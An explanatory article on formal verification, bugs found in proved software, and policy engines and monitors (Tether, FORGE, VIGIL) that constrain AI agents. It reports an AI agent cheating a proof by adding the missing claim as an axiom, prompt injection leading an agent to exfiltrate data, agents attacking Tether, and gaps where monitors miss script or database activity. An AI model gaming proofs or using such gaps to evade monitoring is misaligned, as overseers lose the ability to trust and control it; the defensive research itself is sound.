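Random tests may miss a bug because it is rare. For such cases, Theorem has developed fractional proof decomposition, a method between testing and proof. Theorem's *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* describes it as combining property-based testing with partial evaluation. Partial evaluation works through the parts of a program whose inputs are already fixed, leaving a simpler program for the remaining inputs.

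The benefit comes from splitting one rare event into several likelier ones. Suppose a bug appears only if three independent conditions hold, and a random input meets each of them with a probability of 1 in 100. An ordinary random test triggers the bug with a probability of

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,

so finding it takes a million tests on average.

Now suppose the tester can deal with the conditions one at a time. It takes 100 attempts on average to meet the first. The tester then fixes the part of the input that matters for it and varies only the rest. Another 100 attempts meet the second condition, and 100 more meet the third:

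100 + 100 + 100 = 300.

With six such conditions, the ordinary test needs a trillion attempts and the split version needs 600. In general, if a bug affects one in R inputs, the split version needs 100 · log₁₀₀ R attempts. Theorem therefore says that the amount of testing needed grows with the logarithm of a bug's rarity rather than in proportion to it.

The single-step tests of the machine that tracks secret data saved time in a similar way, by starting from a random state instead of running a long program to reach the right one. In the 24-bit counter example, a test could start with the counter at 16,777,215 and find the fault with a single byte.

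However, the tester must show that the smaller claims together imply the original one, or the split could miss a bug. The program must also be able to reach the starting states, as with the single-step tests. And if a condition depends on the whole input, as a checksum does, there may be no way to meet it in small steps.

Theorem demonstrated its method on a bug in software that Anthropic used to run its models. The bug was in a faster, approximate version of top-K sampling, which limits a language model's choice of next word to the K most probable candidates. Theorem derived its tests from a general description of top-K sampling, without using the code that reproduces the bug, and these tests would have caught it. But Theorem already knew about the bug, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the method finds unknown ones.

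### Wrong answers without a crash

Most faults in enforcement code don't cause a crash. The faulty payment gate pays $200 instead of $100 and keeps running. A gate that allows everything or denies everything would satisfy the theorem about crashes.

Ordinary software has the same problem. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy parts of CPython into Lean and prove theorems about them. This led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. A proof that only rules out crashes would miss most of the other 87%. Maaz and colleagues note that almost all the vulnerabilities in an earlier Anthropic study of smart contracts came from logic bugs.

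The Rust compiler is also meant to enforce safety, by rejecting programs that use memory unsafely. Faisal reports that Claude found a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it. The compiler had accepted such programs for more than seven years.

Anthropic's method can cover more than crashes, because its theorems also rule out failed assertions. An assertion is a condition in the code that stops the program if it is false. For the payment gate, a programmer could write an entry point that reads the input as a list of actions, runs them, and asserts after each one that spent is at most 100. If an action takes nine bytes (one for its type, four for the identifier and four for the amount), an input under 64 MB can contain about seven million actions. The theorem would then rule out overpayment for every such list.

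This proof would fail for the faulty gate. But because the theorem assumes a single thread, it would not rule out the fault in which two simultaneous requests for $60 both succeed. The programmer would also need an assertion to catch wrong denials and a comparison of two runs to check secrecy.

AI agents have already proved some properties of this stronger kind. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, again at the level of machine code. These include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's keys today can't use them to read older messages, and post-compromise security, which means that new messages become secret again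 some time after a theft.

These proofs have about 6.5 million lines, far fewer than Anthropic's 180 million, but the part people have to trust is harder to check. "The program does not crash" fits in one sentence, although people must also trust the models of the processor and of Linux. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of what the processor's instructions do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Both write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such work, but the xv6 project supports their point, because one wrong assumption about the disk made its crash-safety theorem worthless.

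## Bugs found in software that had been proved correct

The xv6 researchers noticed that their crash-safety theorem was worthless before they published the proof. Other teams have found bugs in finished software that had machine-checked proofs. Some of these bugs were in unverified code next to the verified part. Others were in the specification, in a model that differed from the code, or in the tools that check proofs.

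### An overflow underneath a verified zlib

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that for all data d under one gigabyte and every compression level k,

decompress(compress(d, k)) = d.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how a Claude agent searched this code for bugs in 2026. The blogger first removed all theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might have given up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the program for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modeled on known zlib vulnerabilities. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside it.

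The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but may copy far more into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this by declaring a false size for its contents. Every version of Lean up to that time had the bug.

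The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about this part. It used a file's declared size without comparing it with the file's real length, so a tiny file with a declared size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The theorem covers only whether lean-zip can recover the original data from files it compressed itself, whereas an attacker can send any file. The fuzz tests instead looked mainly for crashes and memory errors. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, attributed the absence of memory errors to Lean's type system, so the result is partly evidence for the language and not only for the theorem.

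### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for bugs more systematically in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They spent over eight months on IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. They read the code and specifications, listed the assumptions, and tried to break them. They also built a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

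They found 16 bugs:

| Where the fault was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer that connects verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. |
| The verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed. |
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice. |

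One of the 11 bugs was in code that Rocq generated from a verified function, whose proof did not cover memory use. The function called itself once for every log entry that another computer was missing. After that computer missed more than 500,000 requests, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed.

The build tool's bug shows how a correct prover can still lead to a wrong verdict. IronFleet came with a 64-bit version of the solver Z3 but 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed when it started. The verifier printed a message reporting zero errors, then another saying that the prover had died. The build tool read only the first message, so it accepted every program, including programs that asserted "false".

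IronFleet's specification allowed the server to carry out the same request twice. Suppose a customer sends a request to pay $60, the confirmation gets lost, and the customer's computer sends the request again. The server should recognize the repeat and pay only once. IronFleet's server did this, but Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this protection off, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew about the gap in the specification and did not consider it a bug.

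Developers can look for gaps in a specification by deliberately adding bugs to the code. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of verified code and then runs the verifier. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification may be missing a requirement.

The team found no mistakes in how the three verified systems implemented their main algorithms, while one year of public bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 such mistakes. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. Among the three verified systems, IronFleet had the least unverified code, and the team found no bugs in its network and disk layer.

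Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A single coding mistake can make unverified code violate a property, but a verified component can violate its proved property only if its developers also make a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, that hides the first.

### Raft: a proved algorithm and its implementations

Raft is a popular algorithm for keeping several computers' data identical. The computers elect a leader for a numbered period called a term. The leader writes each command into a log, labels it with the term, and sends it to the others. The command takes effect once a majority has stored it. Raft's main safety property is that all computers apply the same commands in the same order.

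Raft has a machine-checked proof, but in July 2026 Lim and two colleagues at Antithesis, which sells a testing platform, reported finding bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested. Their test sent random commands to three computers while the platform disrupted the network. Each computer calculated a running fingerprint of the commands it had applied. In one run, the fingerprints matched for the first 243 commands, but then one computer applied a different command from the other two.

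One of these implementations, HashiCorp Raft, could fail like this with three computers, A, B and C:

1. A runs for leader in term 5. C votes for A, but the vote is delayed.
2. B runs in term 6, gets C's vote and becomes leader.
3. C's old vote reaches A, which now believes that it leads term 5.
4. A client sends A the command X, and A starts writing it into its log.
5. A receives a heartbeat, a message that shows B is still active. The heartbeat carries the number 6, so A changes its current term to 6.
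6. A finishes the log entry, labels X with term 6 and sends it to the others.

B may have put a different command, Y, at the same position in the log, also with term 6. Raft treats two entries with the same position and term as identical, so the computers don't detect the conflict, and some apply X while others apply Y.

In the algorithm, a computer finishes one operation before it starts the next. HashiCorp's library mostly works this way, but it handles heartbeats separately and immediately, presumably to avoid unnecessary elections. The proved algorithm therefore doesn't include the overlap between steps 4 and 5. The payment gate had the same problem when two requests for $60 arrived together. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) found that such gaps are common, mainly because developers optimize production code heavily and specifications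 rarely include the optimizations.

Two other bugs in the library, in leadership transfer and snapshot installation, could leave computers stuck. Raft's published formal model does not cover these features.

### Trace validation

A better model would describe what the library does. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes such models for HashiCorp Raft and for the Raft library of etcd, a widely used data store. Claude Fable 5.2 derived the models from the code and wrote them in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the permitted steps between them. Engineers chose which features to include and reviewed the safety properties.

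The engineers used trace validation to check that the models matched the code. Programmers add instructions to the code that record each step relevant to the model and the variables that step changes. A run produces a trace, a list of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. A program checks that the model can start in s₀ and permits every step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁. If the trace leaves out some variables, the program looks for values that would make the trace possible.

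For example, suppose that the code is the faulty payment gate and the model is the repaired one:

| Recorded step | Spent | Reserved | Does the model permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| reserve(A, 100) | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| commit(A) | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| cancel(A) | 100 | −100 | No, because A is no longer open |

The check fails at the third step, before the gate has overpaid. Someone then has to decide whether the code or the model is wrong.

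Trace validation cannot show that a model is strict enough, because a model that permits everything matches every trace. But such a model would also permit two computers to apply different commands, so the safety proof would fail. If a model is too strict, the proof may succeed, but trace validation will fail when the code takes a step that the model forbids. Antithesis alternated between tests, proof attempts and model checking, which checks every reachable state of a small configuration. It repaired the code and models until the proofs succeeded and every test run matched the models.

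The final theorems include the rule that all computers apply the same commands in the same order. They hold only for the repaired designs and the modeled features, so they give no guarantee to users of the unrepaired versions. The code was also compared with the model only on recorded runs, so it might still depart from the model in a rare sequence of events that never occurred in a test. A refinement proof would close this gap, but Merz, in *Trace Validation for TLA+*, describes such proofs for distributed programs as tedious, if possible at all.

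Companies can also collect traces from software in daily use. In *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production*, Couvrat (2026) reports that the monitoring company Datadog does this and has found a subtle bug that its ordinary tests had not exposed.

### Cheap proofs of the wrong statement

Until recently, most TLA+ users relied on model checking because proofs took too much work. A model checker might cover three computers, while a proof can cover any number. In *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, Helwer (2026) estimates that model checking gave roughly 80% of the confidence of a proof for 20% of the effort. He thinks this may no longer hold, because people can now pay a company for a decent chance of an automatic proof. But according to Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), the best AI model proved only 44.3% of the 70 hardest targets in a collection of 265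 from real systems and protocols.

Tolmach and Klaus argue that the difficulty has moved to the specification and the model. In one of their two examples, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd's Raft library, and it returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. The TLA+ model passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored close to 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

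The other example is a false piece of arithmetic:

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 · 3ˣ = 45. An AI system that translates mathematics into Lean was given a version of this problem with a wrong answer, and turned it into a statement about natural numbers x. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable. A theorem about a payment gate would be equally useless if it assumed that `spent` was both above and below 100. A developer can rule this out by finding a case that satisfies all the assumptions.

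Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial interest in this argument, but the failure rates they cite come from academic studies. Fonseca and colleagues' results fit the argument less well, since only two of the 16 bugs they found were in a specification. However, experts had written those specifications by hand. If an AI agent writes the specification, the model and the proof, and is rewarded only for finishing the proof, it has an incentive to make the statement easier to prove.

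### False proofs that Lean accepted

A proof assistant such as Lean has a small core, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel has special rules for data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. For some of these types, the kernel dropped some of the parameters before checking them. It could therefore accept an invalid parameter, which was enough to prove a contradiction. Nanoda did check these parameters, but an unrelated bug made it accept the invalid one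 in Kumar's proof.

Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before that report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another kernel bug from the same month, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI researcher then found several more mistakes in the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. Nanoda caught all of these.

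Other proof assistants have had similar bugs. Lawrence Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) traces several bugs in Rocq to the kernel's rules for pattern matching and recursive functions. The proofs about xv6 and the 123 open-source libraries depend on Rocq.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a contradiction in Lean that did not involve the kernel. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. If a program requested one byte at an extremely high position, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean can prove facts with either version, and using both gave a proof that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

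Proofs that use the compiled version rely on the compiler being correct, and Lean records this assumption as an extra axiom. A command that lists a theorem's axioms showed this axiom in the fake proof. The developers fixed the most urgent part of the bug within about three hours and the rest within five days.

### Independent checkers and honest proofs

Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and the zlib case showed that the runtime can contain serious bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now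 Ships with Verified Kernels* that the two versions are very unlikely to share a compiler or runtime bug.

Paulson is skeptical of independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had detected a false proof that the main kernel had accepted, and nanoda had also accepted the Collatz proof. He prefers smaller kernels and has long worked on Isabelle, a competitor that takes this approach. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught the additional bugs from OpenAI's search, which weakens his objection to independent checkers.

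Independent checkers offer less protection against an attacker than against accidents. If two checkers each miss one accidental error in a million, and their faults are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10¹². But an attacker can look for a bug in each and write one proof that exploits both, as happened with the Collatz conjecture. The checks also help only if someone runs them. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted a month later that nobody had yet systematically run the recommended tests on them.

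Kernel bugs are unlikely to hide an error in a proof written in good faith. If a programmer forgets a case in the payment gate, they can't complete the proof for that case. To use the Collatz bug to get past the Lean kernel, they would also have to write a program that sends an invalid definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's normal input checks would reject the definition.

An AI agent trying to finish a proof might take such a route on purpose. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. The agent in the xv6 project tried the simpler method of adding the missing claim as an axiom, which was discovered from the list of axioms.

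The bug in IronFleet's build tool was more dangerous for honest developers. If the prover crashed because the computer ran out of memory, the tool could report a faulty program as verified. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing for this by giving the verifier a false statement, on the same computer that checks the real program, and making sure it reports an error.

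## Policy engines for AI agents

Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the layer that connects verified code to the network and disk. This layer's task is especially difficult when an AI agent types commands into a terminal. A policy engine, the part of an enforcement layer that applies the rules, must determine what a command will do before allowing it, and the command's text often doesn't show this. For example, a command that starts a script may do anything the script contains.

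*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine from Google DeepMind that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. Tether records what the command did, translates the record into a short list of abstract actions, and checks them against a policy written in Lean. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the changes.

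### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Suppose a company keeps its inventory in a file. An agent may read this file for local checks and upload harmless status reports to an outside website, but the inventory must not leave the company.

Tether gives every file a confidentiality label, which is Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order. Here the inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public. In its simplest form, the policy has one rule: the agent may upload a file only if its label is Public. The agent then issues three commands:

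| Command | Abstract action | Decision | Label of the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | upload(report, website) | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report | upload(report, website) | Deny | Sensitive |

Commands 1 and 3 are identical. Cedar evaluates each request independently, so a policy that permits uploads of the report would allow both. Tether blocks command 3 because the copy changed the report's label.

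Let σ(f) be the label of file f, and let T be the label of the agent's context, meaning everything the language model has read so far. Leaving out some details about folders, the most important actions change the labels as follows:

| Abstract action | New label |
|---|---|
| Copy f to g | σ(g) = σ(f) |
| Combine f₁ and f₂ into g | σ(g) = the higher of σ(f₁) and σ(f₂) |
| Read f into the agent's context | T = the higher of T and σ(f) |
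| Write to g from the agent's context | σ(g) = the higher of σ(g) and T |

Copying over a file replaces its label, so copying a public template over the report would make the report Public again. The agent's own label, T, can only rise. If the agent displays the inventory on its screen, T becomes Sensitive, and so does every file the agent writes to from then on. A fuller version of the upload rule also checks T, because the agent could put what it has read into the upload command itself. Under that rule, after displaying the inventory, the agent can upload even a public file only to approved hosts.

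The labels also follow longer routes. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and copies that file over the report, the report still becomes Sensitive, and the same rule stops the upload. Dogwood, Amazon's extension of Cedar, instead searches a log of past events. Sistla and colleagues point out that it needs a separate pattern for each possible chain of copies. With three commands that can copy a file and chains of up to four copies, that makes

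3 + 3² + 3³ + 3⁴ = 120

patterns, and a fifth copy evades all of them. A Dogwood rule could block every file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block unrelated public files.

### From system calls to abstract actions

While a command runs, Tether records the system calls it makes and stores its file changes in a temporary layer. All network traffic must pass through a local proxy, which holds each outgoing request until the policy engine has decided on it.

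Tether then works out which files each process has read. When a process writes to a file, Tether records a copy if the process has read one other file, or a combination if it has read several. When a process prints to the terminal, the text reaches the language model, so Tether records a read for each file the process had opened for reading.

Tether can't track what happens inside a process. If a script reads the inventory and then writes the word "done" to a new file, Tether treats the new file as a copy of the inventory. This causes false alarms, but Tether won't miss a flow of data between files, provided it has recorded the right system calls.

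### The theorems about every policy

The first group of proofs concerns the policy language and holds for any policy. A policy can require other policies. Let L be the decision of its own rules, and let R₁, …, Rₙ be the decisions of the policies it requires. The final decision is

allow if L and all of R₁, …, Rₙ allow, and otherwise deny.

Nobody can therefore override a required policy by adding rules to the policy that requires it, so a company could put its basic restrictions in a required policy and let each project add its own rules. Sistla and colleagues also proved that the order of the rules doesn't matter and that an extra "allow" rule can't cancel a denial.

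Another theorem states that a denied action leaves the state, which consists of all labels and the agent's privileges, unchanged. This follows almost directly from how the language defines a denial, much like Cedar's theorem that a request matching a "forbid" policy is always denied. The theorem is about Tether's model of the computer. Whether a refused command leaves the real disk unchanged depends on the temporary layer, which the proof doesn't cover.

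### Seven invariants of one policy

A policy can satisfy all the laws of the language and still permit something its author wanted to prevent. The policy in Sistla and colleagues' experiments has 24 rules and many exceptions, so a mistake would be easy to overlook. They proved seven invariants of this policy in Lean, for any starting labels and runs of any length. "Tainted" here means that the agent has read data that is Sensitive, Secret or from an untrusted source.

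| Invariant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No secret access | An agent that starts without Secret data never receives any. |
| No tainted escalation | A tainted agent cannot gain administrator rights. |
| System integrity | The agent cannot change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions. |
| No tainted protected edits | A tainted agent cannot use most of these exceptions either. |
| No exfiltration | Secret data stays on local hosts, and Sensitive data reaches only those and the application's own services. |
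| Host blocklist | No data goes to a blocked host. |
| Host allowlist | If the task lists its permitted hosts, the agent can contact no others outside the local network and the application's services. |

The first invariant shows how such a proof works. Suppose T is at most Sensitive. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can change T. The policy permits these actions only if the data's label is at most Sensitive, so T is still at most Sensitive afterwards. By induction, T never becomes Secret.

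This argument is only about labels. If copying a Secret file produced a file labelled Public, the agent could read the copy without T becoming Secret. The theorem therefore defines how data moves separately from how it is labelled, and states that data that was originally Secret never reaches the agent's context.

A language model writes the proofs, and Lean checks them. When a proof fails, the model looks for a counterexample, a list of permitted actions that leads to a forbidden state.

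The invariants depend on the starting labels, which Tether assigns with patterns, for example by marking files with certain names as Secret. In the experiments, a file that matched no pattern was labeled Public and trusted. If someone saves a password in notes.txt and no pattern covers that file, the agent can read and upload the file without violating any invariant.

### Fuzz tests of the translation

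Nobody has proved that Tether translates system calls into the right abstract actions. If it misses a copy, the report keeps its Public label and the upload goes through, although every theorem remains true. Sistla and colleagues tested this part with a form of differential testing:

1. A generator creates a random plan for moving data between files, for example from the inventory to a temporary file and from there to the report. The plan ends with an action that the policy restricts, such as an upload.
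2. The test gives the plan directly to the policy engine as a list of abstract actions. This produces the expected decision and labels.
3. The test also turns the plan into a real script. For each step it picks one of many ways to move data, such as the ordinary copy command, a chain of programs that pass the data along, or a transfer inside the kernel.
4. Tether runs the script and infers the abstract actions from the system calls.
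5. The test compares the resulting decision and labels with the expected ones.

The plan is the specification, so the test needs no formal description of Linux. It can find faults only in the ways of moving data that the generator uses.

The team also had an AI agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get past Tether in ten tasks with up to 15 rounds each. The agent tried to send out a protected file in five tasks and to change one in the other five. A second language model discarded any action outside Tether's scope. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version of Tether and never against the third version.

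The fuzz tests and the attacks exposed several gaps in the translation. One involved hard links, which give a file a second name. If Tether doesn't detect the link, it treats the second name as a new file and may give it a harmless label. The developers fixed the gaps they found. The final result of 0% comes from ten tasks in one simple simulated environment, so it is weak evidence of what a more determined attacker could do.

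The translation is part of Tether's trusted computing base, along with the Linux kernel, the tool that records system calls, the temporary file layer, the network proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. Both Linux and Lean's runtime have had serious bugs.

### Results on recorded runs

To test Tether, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of AI agents from two collections, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the harmless runs, the agent does an ordinary programming or administration job. In the attack runs, it also pursues a harmful side task. For comparison, the team gave the same runs to Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command.

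| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: false alarms | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | LinuxArena: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% of 199 | 2.3% of 218 | 100% of 145 | 5.0% of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts because it received only the command that started each script. But on LinuxArena, Auto Mode with Tether's policy raised a third as many false alarms as Tether and missed two attacks.

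Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested changes to protected files and 7 from contacting undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 refusals justified. The other 17 came from reading secret files, often by accident. For example, an agent that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file on it, so Tether has to treat every file as read.

Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false when attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack. At Tether's overall false-alarm rate of 4.7%, 1,000 runs would produce about 47 false alarms and one real alarm, so about 98% of the alarms would be false.

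The figure of 100% applies only to runs that Tether can follow completely. According to *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* (Küçükkurt and Elasky, 2026), MonitoringBenchHonest contains 550 attack runs and 550 harmless ones. Tether's results cover 36% of the attacks and 40% of the harmless runs. The team left out the others for several reasons:

- Some runs needed outside services that the team could not simulate, or could not be replayed to the end.
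- Some started background processes, which continue after the command has finished and Tether has stopped recording.
- Some used databases. Tether doesn't track which data goes into a database and comes out again.
- Some attacks did nothing that a rule about files, networks or privileges could forbid.

Tether can still stop background processes and database access by prohibiting them. The team estimates that this would intercept another 36.3% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. But many harmless programs also use databases, and these would need a person's approval or would fail. The comparison with Auto Mode also covers only the runs that suit Tether.

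The team also developed the policy on recorded runs from these benchmarks. A language model proposed rules, the team tested them on the runs, and the model revised them until they no longer blocked too many harmless runs. The labels for each task came only from the description of the legitimate job, not from the attack. Still, the shared rules were tuned to these kinds of tasks, so the false alarm rate could be higher on other kinds of work.

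### Actions and facts that a monitor misses

Other policy engines depend on a similar layer between the agent and the rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) states two conditions for its engine, FORGE, to provide its guarantee. The first is complete mediation, as in Anderson's reference monitor. The second is faithful observation, which means that the facts FORGE passes to the policy must be correct, including who is acting and which earlier events may have influenced the action.

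FORGE records messages, tool calls and their results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to every later event that may depend on it. Suppose an agent summarizes a supplier's document that contains hidden instructions to send out internal data. The agent then reads an internal file and tries to email its contents to a stranger. FORGE follows the arrows back from the email and finds both an untrusted document and a sensitive file, so it blocks the email. In a small experiment, an agent that had only a written warning sent the data in all five trials, but it never did so with FORGE in place.

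An unnecessary arrow may cause a false alarm, but a missing one can hide an attack. Sistla and colleagues object that engines of this kind rely on the assumption that each tool's behavior is known in advance. That assumption often fails if an agent can run any shell command.

FORGE's results on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated attacks, also show why complete mediation matters. FORGE reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. The 0.9% includes some actions that the agent attempted but FORGE blocked, and without these the share was 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded put harmful content in the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this experiment.

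This protection reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 83.7% without FORGE to 62.5% with it. A stricter policy, which refused important actions whenever the agent had read anything untrusted, reduced the share to 33.2%.

VIGIL, the monitor by Li and colleagues, checks rules about the order of events in a run. For example, suppose a program estimates how a car's camera has moved, and another step in the process uses the estimate to detect pedestrians. A rule says that the agent must validate every estimate before using it. If the agent skips the validation, each of its tool calls still looks normal. VIGIL turns the recorded run into facts and the rule into a formula:

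for every step that uses an estimate x, some earlier step validated x.

A solver then checks whether the facts contradict the formula. VIGIL treats a step missing from the record as one that never happened, so it needs a complete record of the run.

In a test on 152 runs, VIGIL found 69 of 72 violations and raised eight false alarms on 80 harmless runs. One of the three missed violations happened inside a script, and VIGIL can't observe what a script does. The rule required a check between saving an archive and deleting the original file, but the script did both without the check. Tether's record of system calls would at least have included both operations.

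### One monitor in three versions

In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) looked for mistakes in the policy code by writing the same policy three times. The policy covers four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For example, an agent may send marketing emails only to customers who have agreed to receive them. Only the company's own consent form can record consent, so a customer's claim in the chat to have already agreed doesn't count. After a customer asks for their data to be erased, the agent may not disclose that customer's details again.

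The Python version blocks actions while the agent runs. Auditors can check stored runs with a second version, written in the policy language Rego. The third version is a set of formulas about the order of events, which an existing tool, MonPoly, evaluates. The Python version agreed with MonPoly on all 400 recorded runs compared, and with the Rego version on all 720.

By the 3/N bound, the true rates of disagreement are at most about

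3/400 = 0.75% and 3/720 ≈ 0.42%

at 95% confidence. These bounds apply to runs from the same generators and assume that the runs are independent, which is doubtful. The 400 runs consist of 20 groups of 20, one for each combination of an agent and a type of conversation. Many of the attack conversations are rewordings of a handful of requests. In the worst case, all 20 runs in a group test the same thing, and there are only 20 independent tests. The bound then rises to about 14%. The 720 runs form 36 such groups, which would give a bound of about 8%.

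The three versions also rely on the same program to detect what personal data a message or tool call contains. If it overlooks a date of birth, none of them can block a violation that depends on that data. Kahani and colleagues simulated such errors for the Python version. When the detector missed 10% of the categories of data, up to 12% of the violations got through, depending on the agent and the rule, and up to 60% got through when it missed half.

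### Harm that breaks no rule

An agent that has to repair a login page has permission to edit the page's code. If the agent adds a hidden way to log in without a password, Tether records that it read and changed a file it was allowed to change, just as it would for an honest repair. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena require judging the content of what the agent does. They suggest having a language model make that judgment and pass it to the policy engine as another fact. The guarantee would then depend on the language model being right.

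To find out what rules people want agents to follow, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects had written for AI agents. They found 1,361 rules and sorted them by what a program would need to observe to enforce them:

| What the rule concerns | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes. |
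| The content of files | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring a variable over another. |
| A single action | 29% | Never publish directly to the main version of the code. |
| The order of actions or the flow of data | 16% | Run all tests before saving a new version. |

No check of the agent's files, commands or connections can enforce the rules in the first group. Most rules in the other groups don't contain enough detail to be enforced on their own. "Run all tests" doesn't include the test command, and "don't update dependencies without approval" depends on what the user has approved. Only 26.4% of the rules in the last three groups can be enforced without such information, or about 22% of all 1,361 rules.

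Zheng and colleagues have the agent fill in these details, since it has already read the project's files. Their engine prevents the agent from weakening any rule that was in force before the agent started. But an agent controlled by an attacker may write useless rules, so agent-written rules can't be relied on for security.

### Rules translated from ordinary language

A written rule must also be translated into one that an engine can apply, and one of VIGIL's false alarms came from this step. The original rule restricted bulk calendar changes, but the language model that translated it left out the word "bulk". The solver correctly applied the mistranslated rule, so VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment.

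Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee doesn't cover the translation of written requirements into formal rules. They check whether each requirement has a rule and each rule has a basis in the text. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests a similar safeguard, which translates the rules back into ordinary language to expose differences from the original. The check found 26 of 31 translation errors, or 24 when a different language model did the comparison. In most of the 31, the original sentence gave a permission or a duty, but the translating model recorded only that one thing belongs to another. The missed errors were harder to spot because the translated rule stayed close to the original wording but lost a condition or named the wrong object.

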